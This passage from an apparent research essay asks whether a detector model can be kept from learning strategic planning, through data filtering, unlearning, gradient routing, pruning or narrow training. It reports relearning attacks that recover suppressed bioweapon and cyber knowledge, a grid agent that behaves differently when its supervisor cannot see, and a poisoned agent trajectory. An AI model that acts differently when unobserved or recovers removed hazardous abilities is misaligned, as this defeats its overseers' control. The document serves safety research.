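To explain why filtering worked for biology but backfired for toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that it works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, requires no precise knowledge. A model can pick it up from almost anywhere, and may need to understand it to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

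*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing discussion of AI from the training data made models less likely to misbehave, so filtering can improve how a model tends to behave. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well worked far better.

Planning fits neither side of the conjecture well. It is an ability, which a model can lack in a way that it can't lack a propensity such as rudeness. The reason toxicity filters backfired doesn't obviously apply to planning, because a developer who filters it out wants the model to fail at it, and a model can fail at planning without understanding it. But biology was easy to filter because the knowledge is precise and sits in few documents, and neither is true of planning. In that respect, planning is much closer to a propensity. A filter would therefore probably weaken planning without removing it, and the size of the effect would depend on how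 much exposure a model needs to learn to plan.

### Models that have seen only short plans

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, come closest to directly testing whether filtering can keep planning out. They built an artificial world of crafting tasks set in alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. A model starts with some materials, a few of them useless, and has to make a target item. The recipes form chains. For example, a star elixir needs a ruby matrix, which needs a nymph gel, which needs two of the starting materials. Short tasks take one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. They trained small models from random weights, so they knew exactly how much planning each model's training data contained.

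Each model had eight attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded (pass@8). Models trained only on short tasks solved 93% of the short tasks, 0.8% of the medium-length ones and none of the long ones.

Small mistakes adding up can't explain such a steep drop. These models succeeded in 89.8% of single attempts at short tasks. If a short task takes three steps on average, each step succeeds about 96.5% of the time, so a seven-step task should succeed in about 0.965⁷, or 78%, of attempts. The models actually succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at middle tasks. They had learned to carry out steps reliably but were missing something that longer tasks require. This supports the hope that a developer could filter long plans out of the pretraining data without reducing accuracy at each step.

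However, a small share of the relevant examples was enough to bring much of the ability back. When Men and colleagues added 5% of the available middle-length examples to the training data, success on middle-length tasks rose from 0.8% to 52%. Adding 50% raised it only to 55%. A filter that let through 5% of these examples instead of 50% would therefore have lowered success by only three percentage points.

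Models needed more exposure to learn long tasks. Models trained on all the short and middle examples solved 2.7% of the long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11%, and adding 50% raised it to 79%. In this range, a filter that let through 5% of the long plans would still have been useful.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Adding those first few long examples also cut the single-attempt success rate on middle tasks from 88% to 42%, which is hard to explain unless results vary a good deal with the training mix or from run to run.

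Even a good filter would miss a lot of the planning in real pretraining data. If a fifth of a 500-billion-token collection contains some planning and a filter catches 95% of that text, five billion tokens remain. That is sixteen times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models, although most of it would be far less instructive than a worked example from Men and colleagues' crafting world.

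The crafting world also makes filtering look easier than it is. Men and colleagues could label every example perfectly by counting its steps. Their small models were trained only on those examples, whereas a large language model is trained on text about motives, deadlines and consequences, and might assemble a plan from those. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large models might learn from the few samples that slip through, or from a few examples in the prompt, so filtering would start to become less effective with model size instead of more effective.

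Nobody in the crafting world responds to the model's actions either. The recipes never change and no inspector is watching, so the tasks measure long-horizon agency but not the part of strategic planning that concerns other agents. The failure on longer tasks may not come from an inability to plan, because small language models often do badly on any text longer than what they trained on, and a task with more steps produces a longer text.

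Men and colleagues also tested whether adding bad examples to the training data weakens planning. When the data contained twice as many poor solutions to tasks as good ones, success on medium-length and long tasks fell almost to zero, while the models kept part of their ability on short ones. A developer could similarly add large numbers of plans that don't work to ordinary text. But when O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology documents into training data, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. A smuggling detector trained on bad plans might also predict that smugglers will plan badly.

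### What a planning filter would have to label

A developer would have to specify what the classifier should detect. The definition of strategic planning is a reasonable start, but it is hard to apply, even to documents that plainly contain plans.

A history of a covert weapons programme might say that the organisers set up a trading company abroad, explain that they expected inspectors to be watching their usual suppliers, and report in a later chapter that the parts arrived after three years. A token filter could blank out the explanation and keep the two events. But a model learning to predict the later chapter still does better if it works out what the company was for. Removing the explanation might even give the model more practice at inferring plans, because it would have to work out the reason itself.

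In a novel, a plan may be spread across many pages. Jane Austen's *Emma* is about a young woman who tries to arrange other people's marriages and keeps misjudging how they will react. This is strategic planning, but the words are about walks, dinners and letters, so no list of key terms would catch it. A classifier that reads one page at a time would find little to mark. The developer could drop all fiction, but fiction is one of the main places where a model can learn what people want, believe and hide from one another. The detector needs that knowledge to work out a person's goal from their actions.

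Chess records are the easiest to filter. A game is written as a list of moves such as "Nf3", so simple software could find and delete nearly all recorded games without harming the detector. It's doubtful that this would achieve much, since a model that learns to look ahead in chess may not be able to do so anywhere else.

Rathi and Radford point out a weakness in the whole method. Their classifier marks text about medicine, but the real target is text that makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly coincided in their experiments, but for planning they differ. A management textbook may use the word "strategy" on every page and teach very little planning, while a chess record consists entirely of planning and never uses the word. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each piece of text improves the unwanted ability and filtering on that. A developer would first need a good test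 of planning, and even harmless-looking text might affect a large model's score.

Losing debugging logs would do the most harm. A programmer guesses at the cause of a fault, adds a line of code to test the guess, runs the program and tries again. Twenty rounds of this make a long plan, much like METR's tasks. A model also learns from these logs how programs fail, and the detector needs that knowledge to find malicious code.

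The developer could keep the logs but split them into pairs, each containing an error and the repair that fixed it, and discard the order of the pairs. Results from the models that Men and colleagues trained on short tasks suggest that this could limit how many steps a model can chain together. But the developer would have to do the same to project diaries, court cases and everything else that unfolds over time. A model trained on these fragments might then be worse at connecting a purchase in January with a lease signed in November, which is the kind of connection the detector is meant to make.

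Men and colleagues distinguish *planning patterns* from *planning knowledge*, which helps to explain why these cases are so awkward. A planning pattern is a general routine, such as naming the goal, listing what it requires and dealing first with whatever is missing. Planning knowledge consists of particular procedures, like the recipe for a nymph gel. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about what filtering can remove, it should work on the procedures, which are precise and appear in few documents. A filter would leave the general routine largely intact, because the same routine appears in texts as different as cookbooks and accounts of wars.

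The detector needs the opposite. It has to know smugglers' procedures, and it could manage with a much weaker version of the general routine.

### What the detector would lose

Filtering plans out of the pretraining data would probably make a model worse at recognizing them as well as at making them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made models less able to generate it and also less able to identify it. If the same is true of plans, a model that had seen few of them would be bad at telling whether a series of purchases was a plan.

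Rathi and Radford's results look more encouraging at first. Their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than identifying toxic sentences.

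But the same models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed together. A detector with planning filtered out might have a similar problem. It could flag a set of orders as part of an unfamiliar scheme but be unable to distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapon. Since every large company plans its purchases, the detector would have to either flag nearly all of these companies or ignore the signal.

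A narrower filter looks more practical. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could scheme, deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest removing material on how developers test and monitor their models. These documents are fairly rare and use distinctive words, which makes them much more like the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues removed than like text about planning in general. A detector trained without them could still plan, but it would have less information about the people and tests it had to plan around.

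It would need little of that knowledge to find a hidden laboratory. It might need some to investigate a secret AI project, whose staff could be evading this kind of oversight. Filtering would also offer the least protection in those cases, because the seized files might describe the tests in detail, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use withheld facts once they appeared in the prompt.

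## Can planning be unlearned or cut out after training?

Unlearning lets a developer change an existing capable model instead of training another one on filtered text. It costs far less than retraining, and the developer can test the model first to see what to remove. Early methods only hid facts, but newer ones remove them more durably. No published study appears to have unlearned long-horizon planning itself, and the reason the newest methods work on facts may not apply to planning.

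### Three ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods that retrain the weights minimise a weighted sum of two losses, as Xu, Du and colleagues explain in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). One loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the other stays low as long as the model still does well on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in how they define "worse".

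*Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

*L* = −*L*(forget) + α*L*(retain)

Each loss on the right measures how badly the model predicts the text. Training normally lowers the loss, but the minus sign makes training raise it on the forget set. The constant α sets the weight of the retain set.

The loss on a single word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. This loss has no upper limit, so training to raise it can keep pushing *p* towards zero and damage the whole model. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used a close relative of this method to remove biology knowledge from a model called Zephyr. The model's perplexity on ordinary web pages, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose from 7.9 to about two billion.

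*Entropy maximisation* aims to make the model uncertain instead of wrong:

*L* = −*H*(forget) + α*L*(retain), where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*H* is the entropy of the model's prediction, averaged over the forget set, and the sum runs over every word that could come next. Say a model is choosing between four years for the founding of the World Health Organization, and gives 97% to 1948 and 1% to each of the others. Its entropy is about 0.17. If it gave each year 25%, its entropy would be log 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum for four options. Training can't raise the entropy past that maximum, so it is less likely to become unstable with this loss than with gradient difference.

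*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) targets the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token *t* as a long list of numbers, *h*(*t*). RMU pushes this list towards a fixed random list **u**, multiplied by a constant *c*:

*L* = Σ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + αΣ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

The first sum covers the forget set, the second covers the retain set, and *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's activity. When the text is about viruses, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless signal whatever the question was. On other text, they should receive the same signal as before.

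### Unlearned facts come back

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning should have zero mutual information with the correct answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had unlearned the date should not predictably differ.

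Nobody can directly measure whether unlearned facts remain in a large model's weights, so researchers designed a relearning test. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts wouldn't help anyone guess the others. They trained the model to unlearn all five groups, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the fine-tuning never mentioned the facts in the fifth group, any that the model could recall again must still have been in the weights.

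Deeb and Roger found that most unlearned facts returned after retraining. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The forgotten dates of historical events came back even when the researchers strengthened RMU so much that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

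They found a partial exception when they taught a model some invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. An ability that a model acquires late may therefore be easier to remove, though the evidence comes from a single set of made-up facts. This could matter for planning, because developers often strengthen long-horizon behaviour by reinforcement learning after pretraining.

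Doshi and Stickland reversed the unlearning without using related facts. Llama 3 8B scored 69.6% on biology questions before RMU and 13.6% afterwards. After they fine-tuned it on ordinary web text, it scored 69.5%. Zephyr went from 64.6% to 9.7% and back up to 59.9%. In most cases, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery, far too few to teach a model biology from miscellaneous web pages. They concluded that unlearning had taught the models a filter that stopped them from answering. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed.

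### More durable removal since 2025

These failures probably happened because unlearning damaged the wrong parts of the model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that a model can become worse at completing "The capital of France is Paris" in several ways. It might lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the knowledge that a name should follow "is". They found that unlearning this sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later training on almost any text repairs general knowledge, such as the meaning of "capital", and the fact returns with it.

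In their experiments, unlearning could become reversible once it had raised the loss on the retain set by as little as 0.1%. Their method is therefore designed to avoid changing shared knowledge. Before each update, it finds the patterns of internal activity common across the training texts and removes them from the calculation, so the update targets what is specific to the unwanted fact. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy after a relearning attack by over 30 times as much as the best earlier method they tested, and did about a thirtieth of the damage to general performance.

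Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, gave a mathematical account of the same weakness. They divided a model's internal activity into directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along each one from text to text. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions with the greatest variation. After *T* steps of retraining, the share of the change that retraining has undone in direction *k* is approximately

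1 − exp(−*c*σ*ₖ*²*T*)

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance in that direction and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ*ₖ*² is 0.3, ten steps undo 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps undo only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore adjusted the loss so that unlearning acts on the directions with little variation.

They combined this with Sondej and Yang's method and ran Deeb and Roger's test on questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

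| Treatment of Llama 3.1 8B | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after retraining | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Sondej and Yang | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Sondej and Yang with the change by Xiao and colleagues | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The combined method left general knowledge almost intact. Scores on a broad exam fell from 65.1% to 64.7% in the cyber experiment and to 64.5% in the biology one, while RMU cut them to 52.8% and 45.5%. On biology questions, the model scored close to chance even after retraining.

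These experiments used facts that the retraining did not teach. An attacker who has the missing documents can still teach them to the model, so the comparison with a never-exposed model matters as well. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for a method that updates each table of weights as a whole instead of number by number. The researchers retrained on a tenth of the forget set and measured how short an opening the model needed to complete a forgotten answer. Their best version stayed close to the never-exposed model throughout, although this was a fairly small amount of retraining. (A developer could also distil an unlearned model into a new one, in the hope of leaving hidden knowledge behind.)

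### Removing skills instead of facts

Planning is a skill, and researchers have tried to remove a few skills. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) targeted school mathematics, Python programming and comprehension of seven languages, one at a time. Its better method records a model's internal activity while the model handles problems that use the unwanted skill. For each number in that activity, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treats values between μ − ασ and μ + ασ as typical, for a chosen α. Together, these ranges form a box in thousands of dimensions. If a new query produces activity inside the box, the software replaces the model's answer with a message that the query isn't valid.

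Skills were easy to tell apart this way. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained nearly every mathematics query and no programming queries. Most of the targeted skills lost more than 80% of their original performance, while other skills and general knowledge lost less than 10%.

The method hides the mathematical skill completely but never changes the weights, so anyone who copied them and ran them without the extra software would have the skill back with no retraining. Li, Sun and Weng reported no relearning test. The box might also be a poor fit for a detector, because reading a smuggler's plan could produce much the same activity as writing one.

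Their other method, which adjusts the activity of individual neurons, gives a better idea of how much skills overlap. When they used it to suppress German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the model also got significantly worse at one or more of the other languages. Pruning did even more damage. When they deleted just 0.01% of neurons to remove programming, the model produced nonsense.

ToolDelete does change the weights, removing a model's learned ability to use particular software tools, such as an online service it calls to look something up. Xu and colleagues report that deleting a fifth of one model's tools cut its score on tasks needing those tools from 75.7 to 28.7. Its score with the other tools barely moved, from 73.1 to 73.3, and its general score slipped from 24.1 to 23.1. The tests they describe don't include retraining on the deleted tools. Knowing how to call one tool is also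 a much narrower ability than programming, and perhaps closer to knowing a fact.

The closest work to unlearning planning is on unlearning whole sequences of actions. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a household agent whose training data contained a poisoned solution. When asked to put an alarm clock on a desk, the agent also runs the microwave. Running a microwave is usually harmless, so the developer wants the agent to unlearn this sequence but still be able to run a microwave.

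Shi and Wang's method uses reinforcement learning. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Shi and Wang add the unwanted sequence to the group, as if the agent had just produced it, and give it a reward slightly below the worst real attempt. They calculate the average from the real attempts alone. For example, four real attempts might get 10 each and the unwanted sequence 9.9. If all five counted towards the average, training would strengthen the four real attempts only because the unwanted sequence had lowered the average. With the separate average, training leaves those four alone and applies a small, limited penalty to the unwanted sequence.

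Agents in simulated housework and online shopping unlearned the chosen sequences and kept completing their tasks. Shi and Wang count this as success, but a developer trying to suppress planning would not, because an agent that loses one route to a goal and finds another can still plan. For the same reason, unlearning a list of known smuggling schemes would not stop a capable model from inventing a new one.

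### Confining an ability to weights that developers can delete

Unlearning is hard partly because a model spreads each ability across its weights. Developers could instead choose during pretraining which part of the network will hold an ability, then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling the gradient, the list of adjustments that each example would make to the weights. Ordinary training applies all of these adjustments, but gradient routing blocks some of them, depending on the example, so that text marked as related to the ability mainly changes a reserved part of the network.

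In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They marked only some of these stories, to imitate a developer with incomplete labels. With these partial labels, deleting the reserved part of the model worked better than filtering out the marked stories, both immediately and after retraining on 64 forest stories. When they marked every such story, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the remaining stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

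Its advantage with incomplete labels comes from an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the reserved part has become useful for predicting marked text, the model also uses it on similar unmarked text, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same thing. For example, when they routed "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity, that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not marked.

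Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and named their version *selective gradient masking*. It treats training text in three ways:

- Text that the developer is confident is unwanted adjusts only the reserved weights.
- For text that the developer is confident is harmless, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
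- Everything else trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The rest of the network had in effect learned from less than 1% of the unmarked Spanish, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

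Their largest experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the masked model knew less biology than models trained on filtered articles. Masking slowed training by about 5% to 6%. When they retrained each model on biology, an RMU model recovered after 13 million tokens, a model trained without the biology articles after 85 million, and the masked model after 92 million. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science also needed 92 million.

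Part of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its recovery was close to that of the model whose training data left out only the biology articles. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to have the same weakness as filtered ones when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

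Only one of the routing experiments involved an agent. Cloud and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a diamond or a ghost on a five-by-five grid, and routed what it learned about each target to a separate module. The supervisor could see which target the agent had reached in only some episodes. Without routing, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the supervisor could see and to go to nearby ghosts when it couldn't. With routing, the agent went mostly to diamonds when it used only the diamond module. It performed as well with 5% supervision as the other methods did with 30%.

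However, both modules could navigate the grid. Routing had separated the agent's propensities, that is, what it aimed for and what it avoided. To suppress planning, a developer would have to isolate the shared ability to navigate in a module they could delete, and the agent would then reach neither target.

### What a forget set for planning would contain

Plans can be about anything, so training a model to unlearn planning could also remove its knowledge of what the plans are about. To avoid this, a developer would need matched examples that share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in whether the model has to plan. For example, both questions in a pair could be about the same purchasing record. The question in the retain set would be what the buyer was probably making, and the question in the forget set would be what the buyer should order next to finish by March without attracting notice.

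Transcripts of AI agents are another source, since they record long series of actions directed at one goal. The developer could put complete transcripts in the forget set and single steps from them in the retain set. After unlearning, the model might still be able to fix one error in a program but no longer be able to work through twenty. Both sets would have to cover many subjects, because a forget set containing only software projects might suppress the model's ability to carry out long programming tasks but not long criminal ones.

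The three loss functions would treat such pairs differently. Gradient difference would make the model bad at predicting how plans continue, and so also bad at predicting what a smuggler will do next. Entropy maximisation would make it unsure how plans continue, with much the same effect. RMU would scramble its internal activity whenever it read text resembling a plan, which a detector does constantly.

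One of Sondej and Yang's failed attempts might suit the detector better. They tried a loss that directly lowers the model's score for the correct next word. The model could no longer recall the forgotten answers but could still pick them out in multiple-choice questions. They rejected this loss because they wanted to remove both abilities, whereas a detector should recognise plans it can't write. But the knowledge evidently stays in the weights, and someone could use the model's judgements to assemble a plan one step at a time.

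Selective gradient masking can work with less complete labels. A developer could mark the clearest cases, such as agent transcripts and project diaries, and rely on absorption to move what the model learns about planning from novels and news into the reserved part of the model. But absorption might take in too much. A part that helps predict plans would probably also help predict arguments, proofs and explanations, so deleting it would make the model worse at those too. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and planning surely makes up a larger share of a normal training collection.

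### How to score the result

Deeb and Roger's test doesn't work for planning because it depends on facts that can't be inferred from one another, whereas practice with some plans makes a model better at others. If planning returned after retraining on a few plans, nobody could tell whether the model had recovered an old ability or learned a new one. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason their test doesn't cover capabilities such as programming.

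Researchers could avoid this difficulty by using Men and colleagues' crafting world, where models trained only on short tasks never learned to do long ones. They could train a model on tasks of every length, make it unlearn the long ones, and then retrain it on short ones. If it started solving long tasks again, the ability must have survived in the weights. They could also retrain the model on long tasks and compare its progress with that of a model never trained on them. Such a comparison model is easy to make in this small world, but very hard to make for a large language model.

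A convincing result would also need to show that the model could still do everything else. The detector has to judge evidence, reason through difficult questions and work out what other people are planning, and a general exam measures none of these well. Accuracy at each step matters too, because a model might fail at long tasks only by making more mistakes per step. In that case, unlearning has made it worse at everything, and better software around it could hide the mistakes.

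### Why a widely used skill may be harder to remove

Sondej and Yang's 84% gives a rough way to calculate how much overlap interferes with unlearning. Let *s* be the similarity between the weight changes that would damage an unwanted ability and those that would damage a wanted one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If both abilities are equally sensitive, a small update that raises the loss on the unwanted one by one unit raises the loss on the wanted one by about *s*. The developer can remove the part of the update that harms the wanted ability, but the rest has only 1 − *s*² of the original effect on the unwanted one.

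For Paris and Madrid, *s* is about 0.84, so roughly 29% of the effect survives, which is enough to be useful. If making a plan and inferring someone else's had a similarity of 0.99, only 2% would survive, and at 1 nothing would. Nobody has measured this similarity for planning, but it's probably high, since inferring a plan involves working out what a planner would do.

A more basic problem is that the newer methods may protect planning instead of removing it. Sondej and Yang treat anything common to many texts as irrelevant, and find these common patterns most effectively in the forget set itself. Texts containing facts about viruses share grammar and general biology, and differ in the dangerous fact each one contains. But the most important thing shared by plans on many subjects is the planning, so the method might protect the general routine and remove details such as which supplier to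 use. Xiao and colleagues' change could have the same effect, because it also steers unlearning away from whatever varies most strongly across the forget set.

If a developer turned this protection off, unlearning would act directly on planning, but also on everything else that uses the same patterns. Later training on ordinary text repairs this kind of damage. Cloud and colleagues note that when two abilities depend on the same computation, removing one may necessarily harm the other.

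Some evidence, however, suggests that planning could be removed. Men and colleagues' models show that a network can plan reliably over five steps but fail over nine, so the result a developer wants is possible, at least in a small artificial world. Li, Sun and Weng could separate mathematics from programming by the model's internal activity, even though the two skills appear to share many neurons. Long-horizon planning might likewise depend on something distinct, such as keeping track of a goal over many steps, which a developer could find and remove. The best place to look may be the late training that strengthens long-horizon behaviour. A developer could route what the model learns during this training into a separate set of weights and delete them, but it would be simpler to start from a copy of the model saved before that training began.

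## Can a detector be trained from scratch on detection alone?

A developer could start from random weights instead of that saved copy and train the network only on detection data, such as orders, payments and files, each labeled by an expert. The training data would include no novels or project diaries, so the network would have no stored planning ability for an attacker to recover. It would be the kind of never-exposed model that developers try to approximate through unlearning.

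A network trained only on detection might be unable to learn the harder parts of the task, or it might learn to look ahead anyway because looking ahead helps with detection.

### A model that has seen only payments

Visa has built a detector of roughly this kind. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a model trained by the company's researchers on billions of card payments and no ordinary text. The model processes a customer's recent payments much as a language model processes words, and learns both to predict the time, amount and merchant of the next payment and to flag anomalous ones. On Visa's confidential measure of anomaly detection, it scored 19.2% higher than the company's existing system.

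A version with 56 million weights also predicted what type of merchant a customer would pay next. It did this better and about 300 times faster than Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion weights that the researchers had fine-tuned for the same job.

Much of the skill at spotting anomalies came from Visa's staff, though, who had designed about 400 extra measurements for each payment. One early version scored 87% below the existing system without these measurements and 7.3% above it with them. A simpler model that saw only one payment at a time scored 7.7% above the existing system, so the early version gained nothing from the customer's history. A later redesign did better, but the researchers suspect that the task depends little on payments far apart in time. If so, the task is mostly matching, which needs no planning.

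Some outside knowledge helped. When the researchers gave the model a language model's representations of the official merchant categories, its lead over the existing system rose from 19.2% to 22.5%. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), on a payment-risk model from Ant International, reports a larger benefit from training on payments from more than one line of business. A model that first trained on one line of business and then adapted to another beat the same design trained from scratch, even with only a quarter of the labelled examples. A model is unlikely to learn much about planning from another business's payments, so a developer could add such data at little risk.

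### When a narrow skill needs broader training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed a task that networks fail to learn from narrow data. The task uses strings of bits (ones and zeros) and a set of switches. In a small version with six bits and two switches, when only switch A is on, the network must determine whether the first three bits contain an odd number of ones. When only switch B is on, it must do the same for the last three bits, and when both are on, for all six.

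For the string 101111, the answer is "even" under A, because the first three bits contain two ones, and "odd" under B, because the last three bits contain three. With both switches on, the answer is "odd", because the whole string contains five ones. A network that can already do A and B can easily work out the combined answer, since the total is odd whenever exactly one of the two parts is odd.

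The strings in the experiment had 64 bits, and each of four switches controlled four of them, so the combined task depended on 16 bits. The network had to learn which bits mattered. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding most of the bits doesn't help, because a network that has found 15 of the 16 is still right only half the time.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it. This is probably because the successful networks solved the simple tasks in their first layer and combined the answers in the second. Networks with only one such layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

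The task is an extreme case because a partly right answer is no better than a guess. In most real tasks a partly right answer is better, so training can improve on it gradually. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Finding a hidden plan probably falls somewhere between driving and this puzzle. A fermenter, a lease and a shipping contract may be suspicious only in combination. To notice this, a network would have to know what a fermenter is for, who owns the company buying it, and what companies of that size usually buy. A developer could teach each of these directly. The broader training in the experiment consisted only of the four simple tasks, so a detector might likewise need training only in the skills that make up detection.

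But planning may be one of those skills, since inferring a plan involves working out what a planner would do. If so, a developer who leaves planning out of the training may get a network that never learns to infer plans, however long it trains. There is also far too little data for a network to discover everything by itself. The networks that failed had two billion examples, and only a small number of covert weapons programmes are known.

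### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model first and then prune it. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that matter least for the wanted task, and developers usually train the network further afterward to repair the damage.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. In one experiment, they used each method to produce a small network that recognised handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning achieved this with smaller networks and fewer examples than the other two methods. In another, to produce a small language model that predicts Python code, they pruned Llama 3.2 1B, distilled a larger Llama model, and trained other models from scratch. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models again did best.

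But pruning may leave unwanted skills behind. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of switch tasks, then pruned them as far as they could while preserving one family. A little more training could often bring back part of the other. A network spreads its skills across its neurons, so the neurons that one skill needs may also carry part of another. The skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others, even when the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

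They could prevent this in the small networks by adding a penalty during further training on the wanted task:

*R* = Σ √(Σθ²)

The inner sum adds the squares of all the weights θ attached to one neuron, and the outer sum runs over the neurons. The penalty pushes a neuron's weights towards zero together, unless the neuron helps with the wanted task. After this treatment, the unwanted skill no longer came back, however much of the network was pruned.

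It is unclear whether this would work in a language model. When Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama at random, it recovered on Python about as well as when they pruned the neurons that seemed least important for Python, so they evidently hadn't found a separate group of Python neurons to keep. They also didn't test what else the pruned digit and language models could still do, so we can't tell from the models' advantage on the wanted task whether they had become safely narrow. A detector pruned from a general model could still contain much of that model's planning.

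Pruning's advantage may also come mostly from the training a model received before it was pruned. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pruned a model with 8 billion weights to about half its size and compared it with new models of the same design. When each then trained on 50 billion tokens, a model pruned by deleting whole layers averaged 64.4% on eight tests, against 60.7% for the new one. But the pruned model had also benefited from 200 billion tokens of earlier training, and a new model trained on all 250 billion reached 66.2%. Only the finest pruning, which deletes individual weights, kept a small lead in most cases. So with enough data, a developer loses little by starting from scratch. However, Xu and colleagues used general web text throughout, so their result doesn't show that detection data would be enough.

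### Look-ahead from narrow training

Chess provides the clearest evidence that a narrow network can learn to look ahead. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. Given one position, the network immediately returns a probability for each legal move. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, each with one best sequence of moves.

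The researchers tested whether Leela represents the third move in the sequence, the player's own next move after the opponent replies. They changed each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, choosing changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its internal activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. If this lowered the probability Leela gave the right move, the activity at that square had been carrying information the choice depended on.

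The square where the piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Swapping its activity in one of the middle layers had the same average effect as cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less, and even the most influential of them in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

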